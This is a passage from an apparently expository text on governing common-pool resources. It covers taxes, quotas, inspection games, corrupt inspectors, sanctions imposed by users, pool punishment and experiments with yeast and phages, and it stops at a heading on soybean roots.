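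Limiting the number of users is the simplest measure and the least precise. The remaining users each fish more, so cutting nine licences to four lowers total effort only from 90 to 80, and reaching the efficient level of 50 requires cutting to a single licence. Entry limits work better when boats cannot expand. Five boats that can each supply at most 10 units reach the efficient level, although their owners then have an incentive to fit bigger engines. Restrictions on gear may be the cheapest option once enforcement is counted, because inspectors can check gear more easily than catches or the size of fish. FAO reports that economists have tended to dismiss such restrictions as inefficient because they raise the cost of fishing.

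| Measure | Setting for 50 units | What the authority must know to set it | What it must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 44.4 per unit | How returns fall with effort, the number of users, how they respond | Each user's effort |
| Quota | 5.56 units each | The efficient level, and users' costs if these differ | Each user's effort |
| Entry limit | One licence, or five boats held to 10 units | How much effort a licence holder will use | Who is fishing, and with what boat |

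An authority needs some knowledge of the resource to set any fine, tax or quota. Local users usually know more about the resource than a distant ministry, as FAO points out, though a ministry is better at processing the information it receives.

### When monitoring is itself a choice

So far the probability of detection has been fixed. In practice it depends on whether someone chooses to monitor. Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom modelled this choice in 1991 for irrigation systems where farmers take turns drawing water. The farmer whose turn it is can steal by taking more than his share, and a farmer waiting downstream can monitor him.

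Li and colleagues describe a version in which the monitor earns a reward for catching a thief. Let the stolen water be worth 10 to the thief and cost the waiting farmer 10. The fine is 50, monitoring costs 2, and catching a thief pays 8. Monitoring always detects theft. In the table the payoff of the farmer taking his turn comes first:

| | The other monitors | The other does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
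| Steal | −40, −4 | 10, −10 |
| Do not steal | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

No cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium. If nobody steals, monitoring wastes 2. Without monitoring, stealing is profitable, but theft makes monitoring worthwhile, and monitoring makes theft unprofitable. In the only equilibrium, both farmers randomize, each with a frequency that leaves the other indifferent. If m is the frequency of monitoring, theft earns 10 − 50m, which is zero at m = 20%. If s is the frequency of theft, monitoring earns 8s − 2, which is zero at s = 25%.

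If the fine doubles to 100, theft breaks even when m is 10%, so monitoring halves and thieves are half as likely to be fined. The condition for s does not include the fine, so theft stays at 25%. Theft would fall to 12.5% if monitoring cost 1 instead of 2, or if the reward for catching a thief were 16.

This contradicts a well-known result in the economics of crime. As Dominic Spengler recounts, Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the largest possible penalty with the least possible detection. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) treated crime as a game between criminals and police and concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a harsher penalty has no effect on crime at equilibrium.

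The two results rest on different assumptions about who decides how much to monitor. Suppose an authority commits to always watching 15% of turns. With a fine of 50, theft earns 2.5 on average and everyone steals. With a fine of 100, theft loses 5 on average and nobody steals. The larger fine works because the authority does not monitor less when the fine rises. This commitment is hard to keep, because once theft has stopped, patrols cost money and catch no one.

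It also matters who receives the fine. In FAO's version, a thief who is caught loses the water and pays the fine to the farmer who caught him. With the same figures, theft occurs in 3.3% of turns, and doubling the fine cuts it to 1.8% because it also increases the reward for monitoring. But if a monitor notices fewer than one theft in six, a fine of 50 cannot make stealing unprofitable even under constant watch. FAO adds that the model does not explain who sets the fine or why a thief would pay it, so some authority must be involved.

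Theft becomes more common as the number of waiting farmers grows, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit of catching a thief. Suppose the fine is 50 and the reward is 8, as before, but the waiting farmers split the reward equally and each decides independently whether to monitor. Theft then occurs in 56% of turns with two waiting farmers and 87% with three. With four, each farmer's share is 2, which is no more than the cost of monitoring, so nobody monitors. A guard who kept the whole reward would bring theft back down to 25%. Weissing and Ostrom found that specialised guards sometimes improve matters but not always. The same problem arises more generally when users punish each other.

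The paradox arises even if farmers do not calculate. Suppose there are two large populations, one of potential thieves and one of potential monitors, and the more rewarding behaviour spreads in each under the replicator equation. Theft spreads while monitoring is below 20%, monitoring spreads while theft is above 25%, and the two rates follow a closed cycle. Averaged over a cycle, theft is still 25%, whatever the fine. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) shows that the paradox depends on the infinite population of the standard analysis and that chance matters in finite populations. The finite case is the relevant one for a village with a few dozen irrigators, so the claim that fines have no effect on theft looks too strong as practical advice.

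### Fines on a resource that regrows

The fishing ground and the irrigation channel in these examples do not run down with use. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) combines inspection and fines with a resource that follows the logistic equation. The authority grants each user a share in proportion to the present stock. Cooperators take their share and defectors take more. Inspectors catch a defector with probability p and impose a fine β, so the expected fine is pβ. The proportion of cooperators follows the replicator equation.

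In their main example a cooperating population removes 50% of the stock per unit of time, and a population of defectors removes 75%. Defecting brings a user an extra 0.25 × y, where y is the stock as a fraction of its natural size. Cooperators therefore gain ground whenever pβ is larger than 0.25 × y. The outcome depends on the growth rate as well as on the expected fine:

| Growth rate | Expected fine pβ | Cooperators in the end | Stock in the end |
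|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 25% |

At a growth rate of 0.3, the resource disappears even though the fine makes everyone obey the rule, because the rule lets users remove half of the stock while it can regrow by at most 30%. No fine can prevent this, since the legal share itself is too large. At 0.6, whether the resource stays usable or almost disappears depends on enforcement. At 1.0, the resource survives even if everyone defects, and enforcement only affects how much of it is left. Chen and Szolnoki found the same pattern when they simulated 1,000 individual users who copied one another.

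The rule also allows too much harvesting at a growth rate of 0.6. Full compliance leaves the stock at 17% of its natural size and yields a harvest of 83 units. If the authority allowed users to remove 30% of the stock instead of 50%, the stock would remain at half its natural size and the harvest would be 150 units. Raising the fine above the level that secures full compliance would not increase the stock or the harvest.

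Full compliance takes a higher expected fine when the resource grows faster, rising from 0.042 at a growth rate of 0.6 to 0.125 at a growth rate of 1.0. A healthy stock gives defectors more to take, just as restraint by the other eight fishers raises the gain from breaking the limit. The old fines may therefore no longer deter anyone once an authority has rebuilt a stock.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the authority. Inspections cost nothing, their frequency never changes, and harvesting is free, so users have no reason of their own to stop when the resource becomes scarce. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* (Sarkar, 2023) added predators that also eat the fish. With a growth rate of 0.8, an expected fine of 0.25 produced full compliance, and one of 0.05 produced a steady mix of cooperators and defectors. At 0.01, the system cycled endlessly between depletion and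 recovery, as in the model by Weitz and colleagues, because such a small fine deters defectors only when there is little left to take.

Costly enforcement also changes the fish stock an authority should aim for. In work cited by FAO, Jon Sutinen and Peder Andersen showed in 1985 that the best stock then lies between the open-access stock and the one that perfect, free control would allow. At that stock, preventing the remaining illegal fishing would cost more than tolerating it.

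### Inspectors who take bribes

An inspector who catches a thief can report him or take a bribe to stay silent. In the irrigation example, the fine is 50 and the inspector's reward for reporting is 8, so any bribe between 8 and 50 leaves both better off than an honest report. Doubling the fine to 100 widens this range, so heavy fines also let dishonest inspectors collect larger bribes.

Bribery weakens deterrence quickly. Suppose the authority on the fishing ground fines defectors 2,500 and catches one in ten. The expected cost of 250 exceeds the 225 that a fisher gains by taking 10 units. If corrupt inspectors accept a bribe of 500 instead of imposing the fine, the expected cost falls below 225 once more than one inspector in eight is corrupt. If 40% are corrupt, the fine would have to rise above about 3,400 to deter defection, even if the bribe stayed at 500.

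If the inspector kept the fine, a bribe would not be worth more to them than reporting the theft, since no thief would pay more than the fine to escape it. But the inspector would also have a reason to accuse innocent people, and mistaken punishment does harm too.

The effect of penalties for bribery also depends on who is punished. In a model by Spengler (2012), a higher penalty on the person offering the bribe reduces offers, but officials keep their side of the bargain so much more often that completed bribery increases. A higher penalty on the official leads to more offers but less completed bribery.

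*Games of corruption* (Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, 2015) applies evolutionary game theory to illegal logging, which accounts for more than half of the forest loss in many tropical countries. Harvesters may log legally or illegally, and enforcers may be honest or corrupt. The model has two kinds of stable outcome: either harvesters log illegally and few enforcers are honest, or harvesters log legally and most enforcers are honest. Enforcers profit from corruption only where lawbreakers pay them, and harvesters profit from breaking the law only where enforcers are corrupt, so illegal logging and corruption sustain each other. If a forest agency replaces only a few corrupt officers, both may therefore return to their earlier levels.

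These models simplify bribery. *Games of corruption* divides enforcers into honest and corrupt. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019), defectors only sometimes offer bribes, and enforcers only sometimes accept them. *Games of corruption in preventing the overuse of common-pool resources*, by Lee, Jusup and Iwasa, links corruption to the state of the resource. This is plausible because a defector who takes more from a rich stock can also afford a larger bribe.

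Monitoring inspectors to prevent corruption runs into the same problem as monitoring thieves. Joung-Hun Lee and three co-authors modelled this in 2019. According to IIASA (2019), the Austrian research institute where some of the work took place, when anti-corruption measures succeed and corruption becomes rare, checking on officials seems a waste of money, so people stop doing it and corruption returns. Ulf Dieckmann, one of the four, concludes that costly vigilance has to continue even when corruption appears to be low.

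## Theory of sanctions imposed by the users themselves

In many commons, no authority fines people for overuse, and the users deal with it themselves. They shun a neighbour who takes too much, shout at him or cut his nets. Most of these sanctions also hurt the person who imposes them, since cutting nets can start a fight and shunning a neighbour means losing his help. Sethi and Somanathan add such sanctions to the extraction game as a second stage, in which each user can give up some of their own payoff to reduce any other user's.

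Suppose nine fishers have agreed on 5 units of effort each, but one puts in 10. He earns 500 and the others earn 250 each. Another fisher can cut his nets, which costs the cheater 50 and the punisher 10. The cheater has already sold his catch, so the punisher gains nothing and ends the season with 240 instead of 250. In the last season, a fisher who cares only about his own payoff therefore does not punish. Everyone foresees this, so all nine put in 10 units and earn 100 each. In the season before, they know that the last one will end this way whatever they do now, so nobody punishes then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, so the threat of punishment deters nobody in a game with a known last round, however long the game is.

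The argument fails if a sanction costs nothing. Sethi and Somanathan cite a model by David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which cooperation can survive because users punish by ostracism, which is free in the last round. The argument also fails if users care about more than their own payoff, and experiments suggest that many do. Ostrom (2000) reports in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that people pay to punish low contributors even in the last round.

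### Games without a known end

A fishing village rarely knows which season will be its last. Suppose each of the nine keeps to 5 units as long as everyone else does, and all of them go to 10 units for good once anyone breaks the agreement. A fisher who keeps to it earns 275 every season. One who takes 10 units earns 500 once and 100 in every later season, so he gains 225 now and loses 175 a season from then on. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next season. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

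225 ≤ 175 × δ/(1 − δ),

which means δ must be at least 0.56. The threat is credible because 10 units is each fisher's best reply when the others take 10, so nobody has to give up any payoff to carry it out.

A cheat would do better to take 30 units, which earn 900 in the first season, and deterring that requires a discount factor of 0.78. Larger groups need more patient users. If the users aim at the efficient level and a cheat chooses his best effort, the discount factor must be at least 0.53 for two users, 0.74 for nine and 0.96 for 99, because each member of a large group gains little from restraint and so has little to lose by cheating.

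The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that play ends (Rasmusen, 1992). If a fisher values next season's income at 90% of this season's but has a one-in-five chance of moving away before then, his discount factor is 0.72. The threat would stop him from taking 10 units but not 30. The agreement is therefore at risk when people expect to leave, even if they are patient.

Using the one-shot equilibrium as a threat goes back to the economist James Friedman. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved more broadly that if players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any set of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. They proved a similar result for long games with a known end, provided players are almost but not entirely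 certain of one another's payoffs.

Sethi and Somanathan object that the theory of repeated games permits almost anything and so explains little. Suppose the nine fishers hold back in odd seasons and take 10 units each in even ones. With the same threat behind it, this arrangement is an equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 0.75, if a cheat takes 10 units. But communities that achieve restraint generally keep it for a long time, and those that lose it struggle to get it back. The theory gives no reason to expect these two patterns rather than the alternation. Another explanation is that people absorb norms as they grow up, but this leaves open why they absorb one norm and not another.

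### Enforcers

Sethi and Somanathan's own answer drops the calculating user and returns to the replicator equation, now with enforcers alongside cooperators and defectors. Each enforcer punishes every defector. Let each sanction cost the defector D and the enforcer k. The payoffs are then

- cooperator: xₗ(A − w)
- defector: xₕ(A − w) − D × number of enforcers
- enforcer: xₗ(A − w) − k × number of defectors.

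With a low effort of 5, a high effort of 10, D = 50 and k = 10, the nine fishers earn the following:

| Enforcers | Cooperators | Defectors | Enforcer earns | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | – | 250 | 500 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 240 | 250 | 350 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 240 | 250 | 150 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 135 | 175 | 150 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | −5 | – | 100 |

Defection is advantageous against three enforcers but not against seven. The last row shows why a population of defectors is stable, since a lone enforcer has to punish eight people and ends up with a negative payoff, while each defector suffers only one sanction. Sethi and Somanathan prove that this state is stable for all values of D and k, but their proof treats a lone enforcer as a negligible part of the population. In a group of nine, an enforcer who could inflict a loss of 200 on each defector would leave them at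 −50 and himself at −5, so one individual who can inflict large enough losses might make this state unstable.

Restraint can be stable as well. The condition is that the total sanction on a lone defector, if everyone else were an enforcer, exceeds his gain:

nD > (xₕ − xₗ)(A − w).

Here A − w is the return when all hold back, 55 in the example, so a defector gains 5 × 55 = 275 and each sanction must reduce the defector's payoff by more than about 31. (The gain was 225 in the earlier quota example because the defector's own extra effort lowered the return.) If each sanction takes away 50, enforcers must make up at least 275/450, or 61%, of the population, which means six in a group of nine. With only five, a lone defector earns 250, exactly as much as a cooperator.

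Any mix of cooperators and enforcers in which enforcers exceed that share keeps defectors out. No other mixture lasts. Defectors always outcompete cooperators when there are no enforcers, and where defectors and enforcers coexist, a cooperator earns more than an enforcer and spreads. A population therefore ends up with either everybody or nobody showing restraint, depending on its initial mix.

The cost of punishing, k, does not appear in the condition because enforcers bear it only when there is someone to punish. It does affect whether restraint can recover after defectors have spread. In a group of only enforcers and defectors, the share of defectors must be below 56% for restraint to win if k = 10, and below 35% if k = 30.

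### When restraint breaks down

Suppose that three quarters of the fishers are enforcers, well above the 61% threshold, and that the price of fish rises until the net return is 120 − X. A lone defector now gains 5 × 75 = 375, and keeping him out takes 83% enforcers. A few defectors appear, earn more than the rest and multiply. If the price falls back quickly, the group may recover. If it falls back after most fishers have become defectors, the threshold returns to 61%, but hardly any enforcers remain and a new one would earn less than the defectors around him, so the temporary rise in price ends restraint permanently.

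Better boats have the same effect as a higher price, because they raise the return on effort. Higher wages have the opposite effect, since fishing then has to pay more to be worth the time. Sethi and Somanathan expect contact with a larger economy to bring new markets and equipment before it raises wages.

Contact with the outside world can also weaken the sanctions. Exclusion from village festivals hurts less when there is a town nearby. If the damage from each sanction drops from 50 to 30, sanctions from all nine users total 270, which is less than the 275 that a defector gains, so no number of enforcers is enough to deter defection. Outsiders may escape sanctions altogether. If two outsiders take 10 units each from a ground where seven locals take 5 each, each outsider earns 450, while a local cooperator earns 225 and an enforcer earns less. Sethi and Somanathan give this explanation for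 the destruction of oak forest in Kumaun, in northern India, after the colonial government opened the forests to all residents.

A growing population probably weakens restraint too, since people in a large group can be more anonymous, but Sethi and Somanathan do not regard this as certain. If the customary effort per person stays the same, more users lower the return on effort, so each has less to gain by defecting. However, the custom then protects the resource less well.

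As under open access, the fate of the resource depends on whether harvesting is still profitable at the minimum viable stock. In the earlier fishery, that minimum is 100 tonnes, and twenty fishers who limit themselves to 8 units each keep the stock at 756 tonnes. If the custom of restraint fails and each fisher wants to use 11 units, the stock starts to fall. At a cost of 2 per unit, the fishers cut back as it falls, and it settles somewhere above 200 tonnes. At a cost of 0.5, the fish can die out. Sethi and Somanathan prove that whenever a stock survives under stable universal defection, it is larger under restraint. In other cases, the stock survives only under restraint.

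The model therefore has a consequence that fisheries data could test. Users who always played the one-shot Nash equilibrium would reduce the stock smoothly as the price rose. Users with a custom and enforcers would leave the stock unchanged through years of rising prices and then deplete it quickly. Once the group is near its threshold, a small change is enough to cause such a collapse.

### Second-order free riding

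Cooperators in this model limit their own extraction but leave the cost of punishing defectors to the enforcers, which is known as second-order free riding. The deterrent is itself a public good, so providing it raises the same free-rider problem. Punishing cooperators for not punishing would remove their advantage, but this is also costly, and someone would then have to punish those who failed to do it. In theory, a strategy with threats at every level can support restraint. Sethi and Somanathan see little evidence for it, since some of the case studies they cite suggest that communities rarely sanction those who fail to sanction, and one explicitly rules out such sanctions.

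Rankin and colleagues note that punishment is much easier to explain where the punisher loses nothing by it, or where others cooperate more with those who punish. Worker insects that eat other workers' eggs are an example of the first case. Among people, a passing rebuke may come close to it, but cutting a net does not.

Sethi and Somanathan rely on a weaker form of the same idea, that enforcers lose little by sanctioning when defectors are rare. Suppose enforcers make up 70% of the users, cooperators 20% and defectors 10%, with sanctions that lower the defector's payoff by 50 and the enforcer's by 10. Defectors earn about 60 less than cooperators and soon disappear. Until then, an enforcer earns at most 9 less than a cooperator, so enforcers decline only slightly relative to cooperators. Once the defectors have gone, the population is about 75% enforcers and 25% cooperators, and the two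 earn the same.

However, small losses of enforcers add up. If another tenth of the users, drawn evenly from both groups, then start defecting, the defectors disappear again, but only 71% of the users are now enforcers. After a third episode of the same size, the defectors fall to about 3%, then recover and take over the population because too few enforcers remain. Enforcers can also be lost without any defectors. When everyone holds back, nobody can tell an enforcer from a cooperator who would never punish, as *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) notes, so the shares of the two can drift by chance until too few enforcers remain to deter defection.

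Whether restraint lasts depends on whether some people keep becoming enforcers. Sethi and Somanathan give an example with ten users in which a small fraction of people keep switching strategy at random, a third of them to each strategy. At a switching rate of 1%, the population settles at 56% cooperators, 44% enforcers and 0.2% defectors. If people switch only to defection, restraint eventually collapses. The model doesn't explain why some people would keep becoming enforcers.

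### Jointly funded punishment

Users can also pay in advance into a fund that hires a guard, instead of each deciding after the fact whether to confront a defector. Economists call this pool punishment, while punishment by individuals is called peer punishment. On the fishing ground, nine fishers who hold back and pay 50 each for a guard keep 225 each, more than twice what they earn at the Nash level. The fund also exposes second-order free riders, since the others can see who has not paid even in a season when nobody overfishes.

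Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, compared peer and pool punishment in a joint-project game. Five people, drawn at random from a larger population, can each pay 1 into the project, and each payment is tripled and divided among the other four. If all pay, each gains 2, and if nobody pays, all get nothing. People may also stay out and earn 1 elsewhere. Peer punishers fine each free rider 0.7, paying 0.7 per fine. Pool punishers each pay 0.7 into a fund beforehand, and each free rider then loses 0.7 for every person who paid into it. Players copy those who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random.

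The table gives the share of time that punishers dominate a population of 92 when imitation is strict and random trials are very rare:

| | Second-order free riders go unpunished | Second-order free riders pay fines |
|---|---|---|
| Optional project, peer punishment only | 94% | 94% |
| Optional project, pool punishment only | 14% | 100% |
| Optional project, both kinds available | Peer 94%, pool almost never | Pool 100% |
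| Compulsory project | 0 | 0 |

Pool punishment lasts only if people who don't pay into the fund are fined too. In a group of five where the other four have paid, a contributor who skips the fee saves 0.7 but loses 2.8 in fines. Without these fines, he earns more than those who paid, and the fund runs out of money. Under peer punishment, when everyone contributes, a contributor who never punishes earns as much as the punishers, so his type can replace them only by chance, with a probability of 1 in 92. Free riders can then spread again.

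This stability comes with a lower income. Pool punishers earn 1.3 each while they dominate, because they pay for the guard even when there is no one to punish, whereas peer punishers earn 2 when there are no defectors. But the peer regime is more fragile than the 94% figure suggests. If players try a random strategy about once in a hundred updates, people who stay out replace the peer punishers.

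Neither kind of punishment survives if everyone has to take part. If people can leave, they drift away from a group of free riders, who earn nothing among themselves and could earn 1 elsewhere. When hardly anyone is left in the project, a handful of contributors can restart it, sometimes with punishers among them. The nine fishers have no reason to leave, because even at the Nash level each of them earns 100 more than he could elsewhere, so the group stays at that level. The result therefore applies better to commons where overuse has wiped out the whole gain, and hardly at all to users who have nowhere else to go. Sigmund and colleagues also leave out how people set up a fund and who monitors the guard.

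Later models support fining people who don't pay for punishment, but make it harder to explain how the punishment fund arises. In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), which models a structured population, pool punishment lasts only if the fines on second-order free riders are heavy enough to stop them from prevailing. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) notes that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations, even when people can stay out. It finds that a fund that rewards cooperation can start pool punishment if it also rewards those who pay for punishment, and that the rewards fade once pool punishment is established. People may need less prompting than these models suggest. In the experiment reported in *An economic experiment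 reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose pool punishment when it also punished second-order free riders.

Sethi and Somanathan reach a similar conclusion for the commons. If monitoring has a fixed cost, a village may need to hire a guard. The defectors are then the villagers who don't contribute to his pay, and enforcers punish them while the guard deals with overuse. The same kind of threshold applies, but it is probably easier to meet because a missing payment is easier to notice than a few extra fish.

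### Watching only the average

Enforcers need to know who took too much, which becomes harder to find out as a group grows. If every user watches every other, nine users must make 72 checks in total and 100 users must make 9,900. Itao and Kaneko (2025) asked in *Anonymous monitoring enables turn-taking and sustainablity in collective resource governance* whether a group could manage a resource if each member knew only the state of the resource, their own wealth and the group's average wealth.

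In their model, the stock x runs from 0 to 1 and regrows logistically. At each step a player either waits or harvests, and a harvest takes 0.9 of the stock divided by the number of players. Wealth shrinks by a quarter at every step through consumption. A player harvests whenever

x + S × (own wealth) + A × (average wealth) > 0.

A player's strategy consists of two numbers, S and A. Players with more wealth over a generation of 1,000 steps leave more offspring. The offspring inherit S and A with small random changes and join new groups at random.

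In groups of five, S became negative and A positive over 3,000 generations. Itao and Kaneko summarize the result as "wait when rich, harvest when below average". For example, if S = −20 and A = 17 (near the values they examine most closely) and the group's average wealth is 0.12, a player with 0.10 harvests whatever the state of the stock. A player with average wealth harvests if the stock is above 0.36, and one with 0.15 harvests only if it is above 0.96. Harvesting makes a player richer, so he then waits while others harvest. The players form small clusters that take turns harvesting without a schedule.

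The same rule also works as a sanction. A player who harvests too often raises the average, and the others, who are now below it, harvest more. The stock shrinks and everyone's income falls, including the offender's. After a single accidental harvest, a group of five returned to its old rhythm within 15 steps. When Itao and Kaneko made one player permanently greedy, the others kept harvesting more and the stock stayed low. Second-order free riding is less tempting here than in Sethi and Somanathan's model, because a player punishes by taking more for himself. The harm comes later, when the stock is smaller, and affects players who did nothing wrong. Enforcing a rule this way would be dangerous for a resource with a minimum viable stock.

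Two clusters taking turns reach only 54% of the greatest possible total wealth, and the larger cluster does better than the smaller. In three examples, moderate differences between the players' strategies raise this share to 61–68%, because some players then switch clusters, which brings the harvesting rate closer to the optimum. The switching also shares the advantage more evenly.

Selection produces the rule only when many groups compete. For groups of fixed size M, the number of groups needed grows roughly as e^(0.23M), which is 10 groups when M is 10 but about 1,000 when M is 30. If groups start small and expand gradually, the number is about M^1.5, or 164 for groups of 30. Players in a group that has grown already have a workable rule and only need to keep to it, whereas those in a new large group must all find one at once. Itao and Kaneko conclude that institutions are more likely to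 last if people build them in small groups and then extend them. They acknowledge that the model leaves out fluctuations in resources and real users' imperfect view of averages.

### Rewards, punishments and repeated play

*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) combines theories of repeated games and changing resources, which had mostly been separate. Members of a large population meet in pairs and play many rounds. A strategy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is p = 1 and q = 0. The common resource improves when p + q is above 1 and deteriorates when it is below. For instance, players with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 end up cooperating 75% of the time and restore the resource,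 while players with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 cooperate 33% of the time and run it down. Strategies evolve by small changes, and a changed strategy spreads if it earns more against the existing strategy than the existing strategy earns against itself.

If each player can only cooperate with a fixed probability, whatever the partner does, the model reduces to the one by Weitz and colleagues, in which the resource never recovers fully if defection gives the higher payoff in the rich state. With conditional strategies, some populations that start close to tit-for-tat restore the resource completely, even though defection is always the better choice in a single round. Others that start with less cooperative strategies destroy it.

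Mandal and colleagues then add payments by an institution. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner a benefit b, which is larger when the resource is rich. A player who cooperates with a defector receives a reward, and a player who defects against a cooperator pays a penalty. The resource is safe from complete depletion, whatever the starting strategy, only if the reward in the depleted state exceeds c. No penalty can replace this reward, because when nearly everyone defects, defectors seldom meet a cooperator and so seldom pay. The finding matches the condition from the model by Weitz and colleagues that someone must gain by being the first to cooperate when the resource is depleted. However, it depends on the penalty sparing defectors who meet each other. A fine on every act of overuse, like those in the previous section, would still apply when everybody defects.

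Even a sufficient reward may not stabilize the resource. In an example with c = 1, a benefit of 2 in the depleted state and 2.2 in the rich state, and a penalty of 1.6 in the depleted state, the system settles if the reward in the depleted state is above 1.6. Just below that value, cooperation and the resource rise and fall in a permanent cycle.

These incentives come from outside the group, so the model has no second-order free riders and does not show who would provide the rewards. The players also meet in pairs, so each can retaliate against a defector without harming anyone else. If nine fishers share one ground, a fisher who retaliates by fishing more harms all eight others, whereas cutting the defector's nets would harm only him.

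## Experiments with microbes and plants

In the models described so far, researchers chose the payoffs. With microbes and plants, they can measure payoffs as new cells, virus particles or seeds. These organisms cannot negotiate or foresee a shortage, so any restraint they show cannot come from an agreement or from planning. Microbes also reproduce so fast that a new way of using a resource can spread within days or weeks.

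Researchers can also grow the same organism with and without competitors. A test of the theory needs both conditions, because heavy use is a tragedy only if heavy users outcompete restrained users in a mixture but produce less than restrained users when each kind grows alone. A strain that wins in the mixture and also produces more alone is simply better adapted.

Overuse in Hardin's sense also requires a resource that exists before the organisms use it, as his pasture does. Sugar in a flask, bacteria that a virus infects and nutrients in soil all meet this condition. But many well-known experiments study something the microbes make themselves, such as an enzyme, so they test the public goods dilemma instead.

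### Yeast that waste sugar

Baker's yeast can get energy from glucose by respiration or by fermentation. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, respiration yields 32 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, for each molecule of glucose, and fermentation yields only 2. Fermentation therefore benefits a cell only if it processes sugar much faster. If a respiring cell uses 1 unit of glucose an hour and gains 32 units of ATP, while a fermenting cell uses 20 and gains 40, the fermenting cell grows faster as long as there is sugar. But 1,000 units of glucose give a respiring population 32,000 units of ATP and a fermenting one only 2,000. A cell gains nothing by using sugar sparingly if its neighbours consume what it leaves.

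In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast* (2006), MacLean and Gudelj competed a fast, wasteful strain against a slow, efficient one that differed genetically only in how it broke down glucose. Such a pair is fairly easy to make because, as *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* explains, yeast stops fermenting in the presence of oxygen if researchers delete some of the genes for the proteins that carry sugar into the cell. In some environments one strain drove out the other, and in others both survived. The extraction game with two effort levels cannot produce this coexistence, because the heavier user always does better while any rent remains. Yeast seems closer to the models in which the advantage of a behaviour changes with the state of the resource.

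The conflict also depends on how much sugar there is. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* compared yeast strains on media with 0.25% and 1% glucose and found that strains that used sugar faster grew less per unit of sugar (a correlation of −0.74). The relationship disappeared when the comparison included a rich medium. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* found no such trade-off at 15% glucose either. It also reports that fast and efficient yeasts mostly live in different habitats and seldom compete for the same sugar, so the conflict seen in the laboratory may be uncommon in nature.

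### Viruses that use up their bacteria

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Phages in the same place share a stock of bacteria and die out if the bacteria do. The phage T4, which infects *Escherichia coli*, has variants that biologists call "rapacious" and "prudent". Rapacious phages enter and leave their hosts quickly and displace prudent ones when both compete for the same bacteria, but prudent phages produce more offspring when they have the bacteria to themselves. T4 therefore meets both conditions for a tragedy of the commons.

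In 2006, biologists spread the phage T4 and its host *E. coli* over a large network of small populations and varied only the pattern of migration. Rapacious phages evolved when migrants could reach any population in the network, while prudent phages dominated when migration was local. The review *Social Bacteriophages* gives the usual explanation. Rapacious phages grow fast at first but exhaust their hosts, so populations of prudent phages eventually outproduce them. Unrestricted migration removes this disadvantage because phages that have exhausted one population can move on to bacteria that prudent phages have left alive.

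*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, a study of the same system, traced the behaviour to mutations in a single phage gene, rI. These mutations alone can explain why the better competitors were less productive. Frank's model assumes the same trade-off between an individual's share and its group's output. Of all the microbial experiments, those with T4 most closely resemble Hardin's pasture, since the phages consume a resource they did not make and selection can favour either restraint or overuse.

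Dividing a population into separate groups does not always favour restraint, however. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* reports an experiment on a phage of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The researchers had kept 12 phage populations for 300 generations, producing some phages that killed quickly when several infected one cell and others that killed slowly but spread better to new hosts. They then let these phages compete in 24 networks of 12 wells each for about 20 generations, and found that the fast killers can win. This is consistent with theory, because relatives that stay together also compete with one another, which can cancel the benefit of restraint.

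Restraint can also evolve without division into groups. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* (2015) describes an earlier experiment with the phage λ in well-mixed cultures. Early in an epidemic, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful, selection favoured the more virulent strain. As infection became common, it favoured strains that lie dormant inside their hosts. Aggressive exploitation benefits a virus while there are new hosts to infect, much as extra fishing effort benefits a fisher only while fish are abundant.

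All these experiments pair one phage with one host. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (2026) followed a phage in communities of compost microbes for 40 weeks. In closed containers, the phage caused massive outbreaks but showed no detectable evolution. When the researchers let microbes migrate between containers, new phage variants spread and replaced the old ones. The researchers did not measure whether the new variants were more rapacious, but their results suggest that selection seen in a culture of two species can be much weaker, or absent, in a community of many.

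### Soybean roots

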